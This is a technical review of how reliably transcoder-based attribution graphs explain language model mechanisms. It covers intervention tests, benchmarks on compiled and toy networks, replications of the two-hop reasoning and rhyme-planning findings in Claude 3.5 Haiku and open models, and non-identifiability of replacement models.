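Ablating features only where the model succeeded and boosting them only where it failed could produce misleading results, because any disturbance is more likely to hurt performance on successes and improve it on failures. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the interventions on random features active at the same position. Ablating random features sometimes hurt performance, but boosting them didn't improve it. The improvement from boosting planning features is thus stronger evidence than the damage from ablating them.

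They then changed the planning features while freezing all the model's other features. Ablation did less harm, and boosting hurt performance as often as it helped. The direct effect therefore can't explain the original result, and other features must have responded. This supports the intermediate step in the graph, but it doesn't show that the "say an" features carry out that step, because the experiment froze every other feature at once. Freezing only the "say an" features, and then an equal number of other features for comparison, would test the proposed path more precisely.

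Many intervention tests don't make this distinction. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and set the features for Spanish to −2 times their normal values while the model generated a continuation. The model switched to English. The features in the graph's Spanish group are in layers 17 to 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so many of them could affect the choice of words almost directly. The result supports the features' label, but not any particular path through the graph.

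### Correct graphs can fail and wrong ones can pass

A failed intervention doesn't prove that a graph is wrong. The graph may describe the original mechanism correctly, but components that were inactive before the intervention can respond to it and reduce its effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention this as one reason why an ablation's effect may not match the graph's prediction.

Redundancy causes a similar problem without any repair. If two pathways each supply enough evidence for an answer, ablating either one leaves the answer unchanged. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one group of features for sports and another for Jordan. Suppressing either group had a large effect on "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group, as a graph with two parallel paths predicts. If the paths had been fully redundant, the researchers would have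 had to suppress both to change the answer.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2. The model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, rather than the other person mentioned. On prompts where a particular name was correct, ablating one feature for that name reduced its lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits. The model's average lead was 3.71 logits, so the single feature accounted for less than a fifth of it. With fifteen features ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

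They conclude that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it. The 98% figure is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, since each feature mainly affects the prompts for its own preferred name. Ablating fifteen features for various names may remove only one or two important contributions from any one prompt. Accuracy also doesn't change until the correct name loses its entire lead. The change in logits is a more sensitive measure because it can reveal a contribution even when the answer stays the same.

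A wrong graph can also pass an intervention test if a strong perturbation activates computations that the network doesn't use on ordinary text. In the models that Liu and Chen modified, such hidden pathways produced the expected answers, sometimes with activations that looked normal. Repeating an intervention at several strengths gives some protection against this error. An effect that appears only when a feature is pushed far above its usual activation is probably weak evidence of how the network behaves on the original prompt.

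The results also depend on what a researcher puts in place of a removed activation. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.9 across a set of prompts and an activation of 1 on the prompt under study. Setting it to zero lowers it by 1, while setting it to the average lowers it by only 0.1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how such choices affect tests that ablate parts of a model to see whether a circuit reproduces its performance. In their post of the same title, Miller and colleagues identify six ways these experiments often vary and report that scores for three published circuits were highly sensitive to the details. Their work predates CLT graphs, but researchers who ablate transcoder features face the same choice between zero and an average.

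Testing a whole circuit by removing everything else can also mislead. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that ablating many nodes in a large graph can produce almost any result, because a researcher can choose nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose six nodes contribute 4, 3, 1, −1, −2 and −3 to an output of 2. Removing the nodes that contribute 4, 1, −2 and −3 leaves 3 and −1, which still add up to 2, so the remaining circuit reproduces the output exactly without the largest contribution. The commenter suggests ablating nodes at random instead of removing a fixed set completely. Here, removing only some of the four discarded nodes would usually change the output and reveal that they matter.

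## Testing replacements on networks whose algorithm is known

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders gave conflicting accounts of why Gemma 2 2B writes "sell" in the MIT licence. Nobody knows which steps Gemma takes, so we can't tell from the conflict which account is wrong. To find out whether a method recovers the right mechanism, researchers test it on networks whose algorithm they know, either because they built it in or because they worked it out afterwards.

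### Programs compiled into weights

The most certain way to know a network's algorithm is to set the weights by hand, as in the Boolean network and the absolute-value layer, but this becomes laborious for longer algorithms. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates it with a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Operations on individual tokens become MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, so a researcher knows where each variable is and which layer writes it.

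One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and two for the variables the network computes. An MLP writes the first variable, is_x, which is 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions and writes the result as the second variable.

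### Scoring one feature

Suppose a transcoder trained on this MLP has a feature F that activates at 1 on every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and writes 0.9 in the is_x direction. F tracks the variable perfectly, and its decoder has a cosine similarity of 1 with the correct direction, but neither score reflects that F writes too little.

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses what F writes. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a variable with its value from a second input, and compares the result with what the program would give. Suppose the first input is "x a c x" and the second is "a x x x", leaving out the start-of-sequence token. Their values of is_x are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), so replacing the first with the second should raise the output at the last position from 2/4 to 3/4. Replacing F's activations changes the network's is_x to (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1),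 which averages 0.725.

Another feature, G, could represent the embedding of the token "x", which is also in the residual stream. G would track is_x as accurately as F does, but the attention head reads only the is_x direction.

| Intervention after the MLP | Output at the last position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Replace is_x in the program | 0.75 |
| Replace F's activations in the network | 0.725 |
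| Replace G's activations in the network | 0.50 |

F passes with a small error and G fails. A third feature that wrote equally to both directions would pass the intervention, although its cosine similarity with the is_x direction would be only 0.71. Direction-based and intervention-based scores can therefore rank the same features differently.

### Perfect scores on compiled networks

Other tests score a whole circuit instead of one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find which parts of the attention heads belonged to the circuit in four compiled programs. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen part of the circuit above a randomly chosen part outside it. The method scored 1.0 on all four programs.

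This is weak evidence because a part counted as true if it wrote anything non-trivial to the residual stream. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, so the task was largely to separate active parts from inactive ones.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single compression matrix, froze all the other weights, and penalized differences from the original network's final output and from the output of each of its layers. The program for counting "x" needed only six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store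 the position as a single number.

So even with a penalty at every layer, the compressed network reached the right answers through different intermediate states from the original network's. It also no longer had a known algorithm, though the original had been compiled so that its algorithm would be known.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary transformers to carry out a chosen algorithm. Their benchmark contains 86 small networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for choosing between names. They assigned each variable in the algorithm to an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer. During training, they made the same interchange interventions in the algorithm and the network and penalized the network when the outputs differed.

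This does not stop parts of the network without an assigned variable from influencing the answer, so Gupta and colleagues intervened on those parts too and penalized any departure from the correct output. They trained the main 16 networks until both kinds of intervention gave the right result in every validation case.

They then used these 16 networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. A method that tests connections by intervention clearly beat one that uses gradients to learn which components to keep, although an earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had found by hand had not shown which was better. But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the training to 100%, so the way the benchmark was built may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

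InterpBench would also have limits as a test of a transcoder. A researcher knows which MLP holds a variable but not the direction that represents it or the neurons that compute it. Even the circuit is slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only the assigned parts affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, other parts did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

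Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate SAEs because each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations with large-scale superposition from known features, some of which are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. This tests whether an SAE finds the right features, but it can't test whether a transcoder finds the right mechanism, because no network computes the activations.

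### Checking against a solution that training found

Some trained networks are small enough for researchers to work out what they do. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used several of these networks to test a method that splits a network's weight matrices into simple parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. They resemble transcoder features, except that a part counts as active if removing it would change the output, whereas a transcoder feature is active when its input passes a threshold.

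The simplest test network squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Each column of $W$ matters only when its input feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one part per column. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each column with the part closest to it in direction. The average cosine similarity was 1.000, and the parts were on average 99% as long as their columns. The result was nearly as good with 40 features in ten dimensions.

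Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, between the two steps. Their method correctly divided this matrix into as many parts as it has dimensions. An earlier method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) failed on this network. They also argue that a transcoder could keep dividing such a linear map into more and narrower features as its dictionary grew, because each division would make the description sparser, but they didn't train one to check this.

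The correct answer was itself uncertain for a third network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to several functions. The earlier method split the MLP's output matrix into roughly one part per function. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that this was a mistake caused by a poorly chosen setting and that the matrix acts as a single unit, though they admit they were originally unsure which answer was correct. Their own method also split the matrix into about one part per function when they set its sparsity penalty too high, but the reconstruction error then rose. The evidence favours their later answer, but the correct answer was decided partly by using the methods being tested.

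Parameter decomposition can also fail on a network whose algorithm is known. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy network with deliberately redundant mechanisms, where the decomposition missed many of the attention parts. A method that rewards using as few parts as possible also rewards leaving out duplicates, even if the network runs all of them.

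### How many known neurons a replacement recovers

The most direct test of transcoders uses a network trained on natural language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their values on any token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. Most of the neurons are also easy to describe. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether a passage activated it, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss.

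Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the MLP in the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features, with eight active on each token. If $u_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes and $r_j$ the vector that feature $j$ writes, the recovery score is

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. It averages each neuron's similarity to its closest feature.

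| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Recovery of the vectors that neurons write | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder also outperformed the SAE at other sparsity levels and with other kinds of sparsity constraint. The SAE could have represented the correct vectors exactly, but training didn't recover them. These results are good evidence that predicting an MLP's output from its input recovers more of the mechanism than reconstructing the output from itself.

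The transcoder's own score, an average cosine similarity of 0.71, is less reassuring. The transcoder had the same width, sparsity and basic form as the MLP, so it could have copied every neuron, but it reduced the error to 1% without doing so. This score could arise if every feature were about 45 degrees from its neuron's direction, or if the transcoder recovered about 62% of the neurons perfectly and missed the rest. In the second case, each missed neuron would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.24 with the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space, and 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.24 = 0.71.

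A transcoder can learn convenient but unfaithful features even though it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the training inputs. Olah's transcoder memorized a repeated input under the same requirement, and a recovery score of 0.709 is low enough that many features could be wrong here too. Korznikov and colleagues' argument that the requirement rules out such features is therefore too strong.

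This network's neurons are known but its circuits are not, so Korznikov and colleagues had to use ablation to find the circuit for the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They found 11 neurons that together kept 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Removing those neurons left 20% of that probability, so the circuit is incomplete.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on a real MLP, from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained new MLPs of the same kind, called students, to imitate it. An original neuron counted as recovered if one student neuron closely matched both the vectors it reads by and the vector it writes. (Korznikov and colleagues scored reading and writing separately, so one feature could match a neuron's input and another its output.)

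A student as wide as the original recovered 72.6% of the original's 10,240 neurons. Halving the width three times lowered this to 28.2%, then 6.3%, then 0.9%. Accuracy fell much less. The unexplained variance in the MLP's output rose from 2.3% to 15.2%, so the narrowest student still reproduced about 85% of the variance with almost none of the same neurons.

The students reproduced the effects of some missing neurons without having a direct counterpart. For example, one original neuron fires on opening parentheses. A student a quarter of the original's width had its own neuron for parentheses, but that neuron pushed the output the wrong way along the original neuron's direction. A student neuron for em-dashes was enough to push the output the right way in the right places. Someone who interpreted this student would misunderstand how Gemma handles parentheses. However, these students aren't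 sparse transcoders, and the test treats single neurons as the correct units, which may be wrong where several neurons work together.

### From small networks to language models

Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in networks as simple as theirs, it won't give faithful results in the largest language models. This assumes that small networks are easier in every way, but they can be harder in some. The Boolean network, for example, makes it unusually easy for a replacement to use a lookup table. A failure on a small network shows that a method can fail, but to judge whether it will fail in a language model, researchers need to know what caused the failure and whether the same cause is present in the language model.

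A replacement may also score low because the test looks for features that the network doesn't use. According to the title of a 2024 report cited by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. The board state is known from the rules of the game, but the network doesn't have to represent it with those 180 features. For language models, it isn't clear that there is a correct answer to test against. In their later paper on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues write that one would first have to accept that ground-truth mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

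Success on these networks is weaker evidence about how a replacement method will perform on language models than failure is. Lindner and colleagues say that tests on compiled networks should count only as a "minimum bar". Many compiled MLPs are lookup tables, so a transcoder that memorizes its inputs would be correct there but could still be wrong about an MLP that computes by a general rule. Compiled networks also leave out normalization, a suspected cause of mismatch in real networks. The children's-story model is more realistic, but its MLPs, unlike ordinary ones, have the same sparse form as a transcoder.

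Most of these tests also provide little evidence about cross-layer transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to methods with cross-layer features, but they tested a transcoder on a single layer, where no step between layers can go missing. Only the test on the Boolean network checks for missing steps, and a cross-layer transcoder that never merged anything would pass it.

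Another of Bushnaq and colleagues' toy networks could serve as the opposite case. It computes 100 functions with 50 neurons spread over two MLPs, both of which contribute to each function. A CLT should merge the MLPs' contributions in this network but keep the two steps separate in the Boolean network. Training the same kind of CLT on both networks would show whether it distinguishes parallel computation from sequential steps.

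## Two-hop reasoning and rhyme planning checked in the original models

The best-known results from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) concern Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concluded that Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas before it names Austin as the capital, and that it often picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. They tested both conclusions by intervening in Haiku itself. Other researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, sometimes without a replacement model.

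Each finding combines three claims: that an intermediate representation exists (Texas, or the rhyme word), that it affects the answer, and that the network produces the answer mainly through it. These claims are separate because a network can hold a representation it never uses, or use one while getting most of its answer another way.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Their results therefore show what Haiku does on particular prompts but don't measure how often it does so.

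### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the two-step reasoning exists alongside this shortcut.

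To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features in Haiku to negative multiples of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave words that aren't capitals.

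The researchers also swapped one state for another. They took the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but needed a stronger injection.

The swap is the most informative of these tests. Suppressing Dallas can't separate the two routes, because both start there, and some of the drop in the Texas features may be an automatic result of constrained patching. The swap leaves the word "Dallas" in the prompt, and Haiku's own later layers still produce the right capital for the new state. This is good evidence that Haiku can turn a representation of a state into the name of its capital, but weaker evidence for the earlier step from Dallas to Texas.

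### How much of the answer goes through Texas

A successful swap doesn't show that most of the support for "Austin" comes through Texas. Suppose a researcher replaces Texas with California in two made-up networks, each of which originally gives "Austin" 5 units of support. In the first, 3 units come through Texas and 2 directly from Dallas, while in the second, 2 come through Texas and 3 directly from Dallas.

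| Intervention | Mostly through Texas: Austin, Sacramento | Mostly direct: Austin, Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Texas set to zero, California added at the same strength | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Texas reversed, California added at the same strength | −1, 3 | 1, 2 |

Setting Texas to zero changes only the first network's answer, while reversing it changes both, because the negative Texas signal also cancels support from the direct path. Lindsey and colleagues used negative values, so their swap would probably have succeeded in either kind of network. A better test would be to set Texas to zero, keep the direct paths in place, and record how much of Austin's lead over other capitals remained. The published interventions don't separate the contribution of Texas from that of the direct paths.

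CLTs have a known tendency to leave out intermediate steps, so a Texas step that appears in a CLT graph is somewhat more credible. The direct paths are less certain, since a shortcut feature could have created them.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which may instead add steps, offer a comparison. In the follow-up on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", made with the open *circuit-tracer* library, whose first release worked with PLTs. Gemma activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and this graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Gemma's circuits for such questions look similar to Claude's.

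Both parts of the Haiku graph have a counterpart in a much smaller model that anyone can inspect. The replication isn't fully independent, because several people worked on both studies. It also can't confirm the details of Haiku's graph, since two networks may compute the same answer in different ways.

None of these graphs explains why information about Texas moves from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, because their attention patterns are frozen. Neuronpedia (2026) has since presented a Dallas graph that replaces attention as well as the MLPs, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. It also lets users make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing attention could supply the missing explanation, but it also puts more trained approximations between the graph and the network.

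### Two-hop recall without a replacement model

Researchers studied two-hop questions before attribution graphs existed. They call the intermediate answer, such as Texas, the bridge entity, and look for it by training probes (small classifiers) on a network's activations or by patching activations from one prompt into another.

The clearest positive result comes from *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), which studied models trained on multi-hop questions. Probes recovered the bridge entities from the models' activations. The researchers then patched in activations from a question that differed in just one bridge entity, and averaged the effects over 3,000 held-out questions. They concluded that the models look up the bridge entities one after another through successive layers. This supports the same kind of mechanism as the Haiku graph without relying on a transcoder,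 but the models needed a great deal of training data to learn it.

A network that has learned both facts may still fail to connect them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a simple two-hop task couldn't produce the final answer at all on combinations unlike those in training. Patching showed that the bridge entity did not link the hops in these cases.

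The researchers think the models failed because the first hop outputs the bridge entity, the second takes it as an input, and nothing in training required the network to treat the two as the same thing. Adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself let the models chain the facts. The researchers consider this equivalence trivial for well-trained language models, so the failure may not apply to Haiku.

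Existing language models also fail to combine facts, though less completely. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models answer each single-hop question correctly but fail the combined one. Even when a model retrieves the right bridge entity, its higher layers often don't use it. Finding Texas in the activations would therefore not be enough to show that a model reasons through it.

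Researchers also dispute the order of the steps. Back-patching, an intervention that copies activations from deeper layers into shallower ones, improves answers to multi-hop questions. One natural explanation is that the model found the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have used it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another, in which the deeper activations make the model more likely to recall entities from later hops, which helps it select the answer. On that account, back-patching can help even if the model doesn't work through the hops in a strict order.

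There is reasonably good evidence that Haiku represents the state and that this representation can change its answer. The CLT supplied the directions for the swap, but Haiku itself produced "Sacramento", so that result holds even if the graph is wrong about other steps. Work without replacement models shows that transformers can reason through a bridge entity but often don't. No published test shows that Haiku reaches "Austin" mainly through its representation of Texas.

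### "Rabbit" before the line begins

To study rhyme planning, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traces back to the newline between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promote the final word. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, based on the rhyme and the meaning so far.

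Suppressing the features for planned words at the newline, or injecting others there, strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. To check whether the location mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at each token in turn and injected "green", a planning feature from a different poem. This had an effect only at the newline.

The researchers also tested whether the plan shapes the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to fit the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then had Haiku rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that the line's structure changed to reach the new ending.

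In a broader test, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the four printed "rabbit" successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

The 70% shows that a strong signal added by researchers at the newline can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku plans without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the CLT lacked the right features or because Haiku hadn't planned. Suppression is better evidence that Haiku was using the plan in the carrot poem, because it removes something that was already there. It supports all three claims for that poem more strongly than the Dallas tests support them for the Dallas prompt, but the detailed evidence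 comes from very few poems.

### Sparse features in Gemma and Qwen

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tried to repeat the experiment on a small open model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders, and got a different result. Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Suppressing its "habit" features didn't change the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvises, combining cues from sound and theme late in the line. The result shows that a model can complete the same couplet without an apparent plan, but it doesn't count against the Haiku finding, because it comes from one poem and a much smaller model.

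Hanna and Ameisen ran a larger study of rhyming in the Qwen-3 models from their "accountant" experiment. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The larger models' graphs show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In all but the smallest model, boosting these features made the rhyme arrive more than two tokens early. Reversing them cut the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that the models had always rhymed correctly.

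Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The rhyme sound at the end of the first line therefore affects the final word, but this alone doesn't show that the models prepare for that word.

To test whether the model had prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then asked the steered model to finish both. If the new line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line. It produced the rhyme at about the same rate after both.

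The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. Features for "night" sometimes activated before the phrase "in the night", and steering with such features in simple stories could produce the whole phrase. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of steered outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

This is good evidence against long-range planning as the usual mechanism in these models, but Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering may have left part of the original rhyme in place. A negative result from transcoder features can mean either that the network has no plan or that the transcoder didn't capture it.

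### Steering and patching without transcoders

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, avoided this problem by working directly with activations. They averaged a model's activations at one position over lines that end in one rhyme sound, such as "-ight", and subtracted the average for another sound. Adding the difference at a single token steers the model from the second rhyme toward the first. They tested ten rhyme sounds on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

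Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. Steering on the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

A change in the second line's last word is hard to interpret as evidence of planning, because the intervention may only change how the model represents the sound at the end of the first line. A model that used that sound to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would respond in the same way.

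In another test, more useful here, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the unsteered model for a new ending. All the models returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the words before the rhyme must have made it more likely. Second lines written under steering led to the new sound at similar rates.

On this basis, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that models prepare for a rhyme. The results conflict less than this suggests, partly because Maar and colleagues' test counts any preparation, including a final phrase such as "bathed in golden", which makes "light" likely. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced much of the effect to two attention heads that usually matter only toward the end of the line. In four couplets, patching those heads alone recovered 59% to 93% of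 the effect of steering on the choice between continuations. This fits short-range preparation better than a plan for the whole line. They also steered toward a sound in these tests rather than a particular word such as "rabbit".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models represent with what they use. Their 14 models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and had up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, and the signal became stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and measured how often the model switched to it. These are the results when they replaced the activations at every layer:

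| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the rhyme information at the newline. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also had that information there, but Ma and Rui found that changing it had almost no effect. Probes alone would have suggested a plan at the newline in all three families.

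The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. When Ma and Rui patched a single layer in Gemma 3 27B, the rate for the best layer averaged 63% but ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. They scored only the final rhyme, so their results don't show whether the newline shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

A model could read the newline and still produce the near-zero results. When researchers patch the newline, the last word keeps its original activations, and a model that reads both positions might follow the last word. Maar and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Gemma 3 27B. The model still planned well when they blocked attention to only the last word or only the newline, but rhymed poorly when they blocked both. The newline therefore isn't the only route, even in an open model that resembles Haiku in this respect.

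Ma and Rui traced the information at Gemma's newline to five attention heads that copy it from the last word. Patching only this path produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while patching MLP outputs at the newline never did.

Even without the replacement model, there is strong evidence that the rhyme sound at the end of the first line affects the final word of the second, and reasonable evidence that it affects some of the words before it. A few models also use the newline, as Haiku appears to. The most striking claim, that a model chooses a particular word and writes the whole line to lead to it, is based mainly on evidence from Haiku and features from its CLT.

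### What only Anthropic can check

Haiku's weights and its CLT are not public, so the rhyme findings "cannot be independently reproduced," as Maar and colleagues point out. The same is true of the Dallas findings. Outside researchers can't measure how much support for "Austin" bypasses Texas, or tell whether Haiku improvised in the poems without planned-word features or the CLT missed the plan. According to Maar and colleagues, the original study didn't analyze activations on the last word of the first line, so Haiku may have the same redundancy as Gemma 3 27B.

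Anthropic could test much of this without the CLT. Its researchers could copy activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt at different layers and positions and see where the answer changes to "Sacramento". For the rhymes, they could repeat Ma and Rui's patching at both the last word and the newline.

Separating a planned word from a planned sound would require two first lines that end in the same sound but lead Haiku to different words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". If copying activations at the newline from one poem to the other changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, that would confirm the original claim without relying on the CLT's features.

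## Several replacements for one network: non-identifiability and unstable graphs

Training a second transcoder on the same network and data with a different random seed usually produces different features and therefore a different attribution graph. The two graphs sometimes describe the same computation in different terms, and sometimes imply things about the network that can't both be true.

Let $f$ be the original network, $D$ the data, $L(g; f, D)$ the loss of a replacement $g$, and $\varepsilon$ the highest loss that researchers accept. The replacements that fit are

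$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\,g : L(g; f, D) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Training returns one member of this set, and the random seed partly determines which one. If the set contains replacements whose internal graphs differ by more than the order of their features, the mechanism is non-identifiable from this evidence. Adding a requirement, such as matching every layer's activations, can shrink the set but may still leave more than one graph.

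### Three networks with the same outputs

If true is 1 and false is 0, a "sum network" can compute $a$ XOR $b$ as

$$s = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad t = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = s - 2t,$$

and a "difference network" as

$$p = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad \text{output} = p + q.$$

The sum network counts the inputs that are on and corrects the total when both are. The difference network checks whether one input is larger than the other. A third, the "bypass network", computes $s$ and $t$ as the sum network does but takes its output from $p + q$, so $s$ and $t$ have no effect on the output. Suppose the sum network is the original.

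| Evidence | Sum network (original) | Difference network | Bypass network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the four inputs | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| $s$ and $t$ on (1, 1) | 2, 1 | absent | 2, 1 |
| Output on (1, 1) with $t$ set to 0 | 2 | no $t$ to change | 0 |
| Output on (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs on the four inputs can't separate the networks. Recording $s$ and $t$ rules out the difference network, and setting $t$ to 0 rules out the bypass network. Reading the weights would also rule out the bypass network, because the weight from $t$ to the output is −2 in the original and 0 in the bypass network. The output on (0.5, 0.5) is enough to separate the original from both others, but a researcher would have to think of trying that input.

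Researchers who study a language model have all of its weights and activations, but they can't compare it with a transcoder weight by weight, because the transcoder has its own weights in a different arrangement. Interventions are therefore especially important, since, like the bypass network, a CLT that skips a step can match every recorded activation.

### Counting the explanations that pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation allow only one explanation. It calls two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same strategy but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. To count such explanations, the researchers trained networks small enough to search thoroughly, including one that computes XOR with two hidden layers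 of three neurons.

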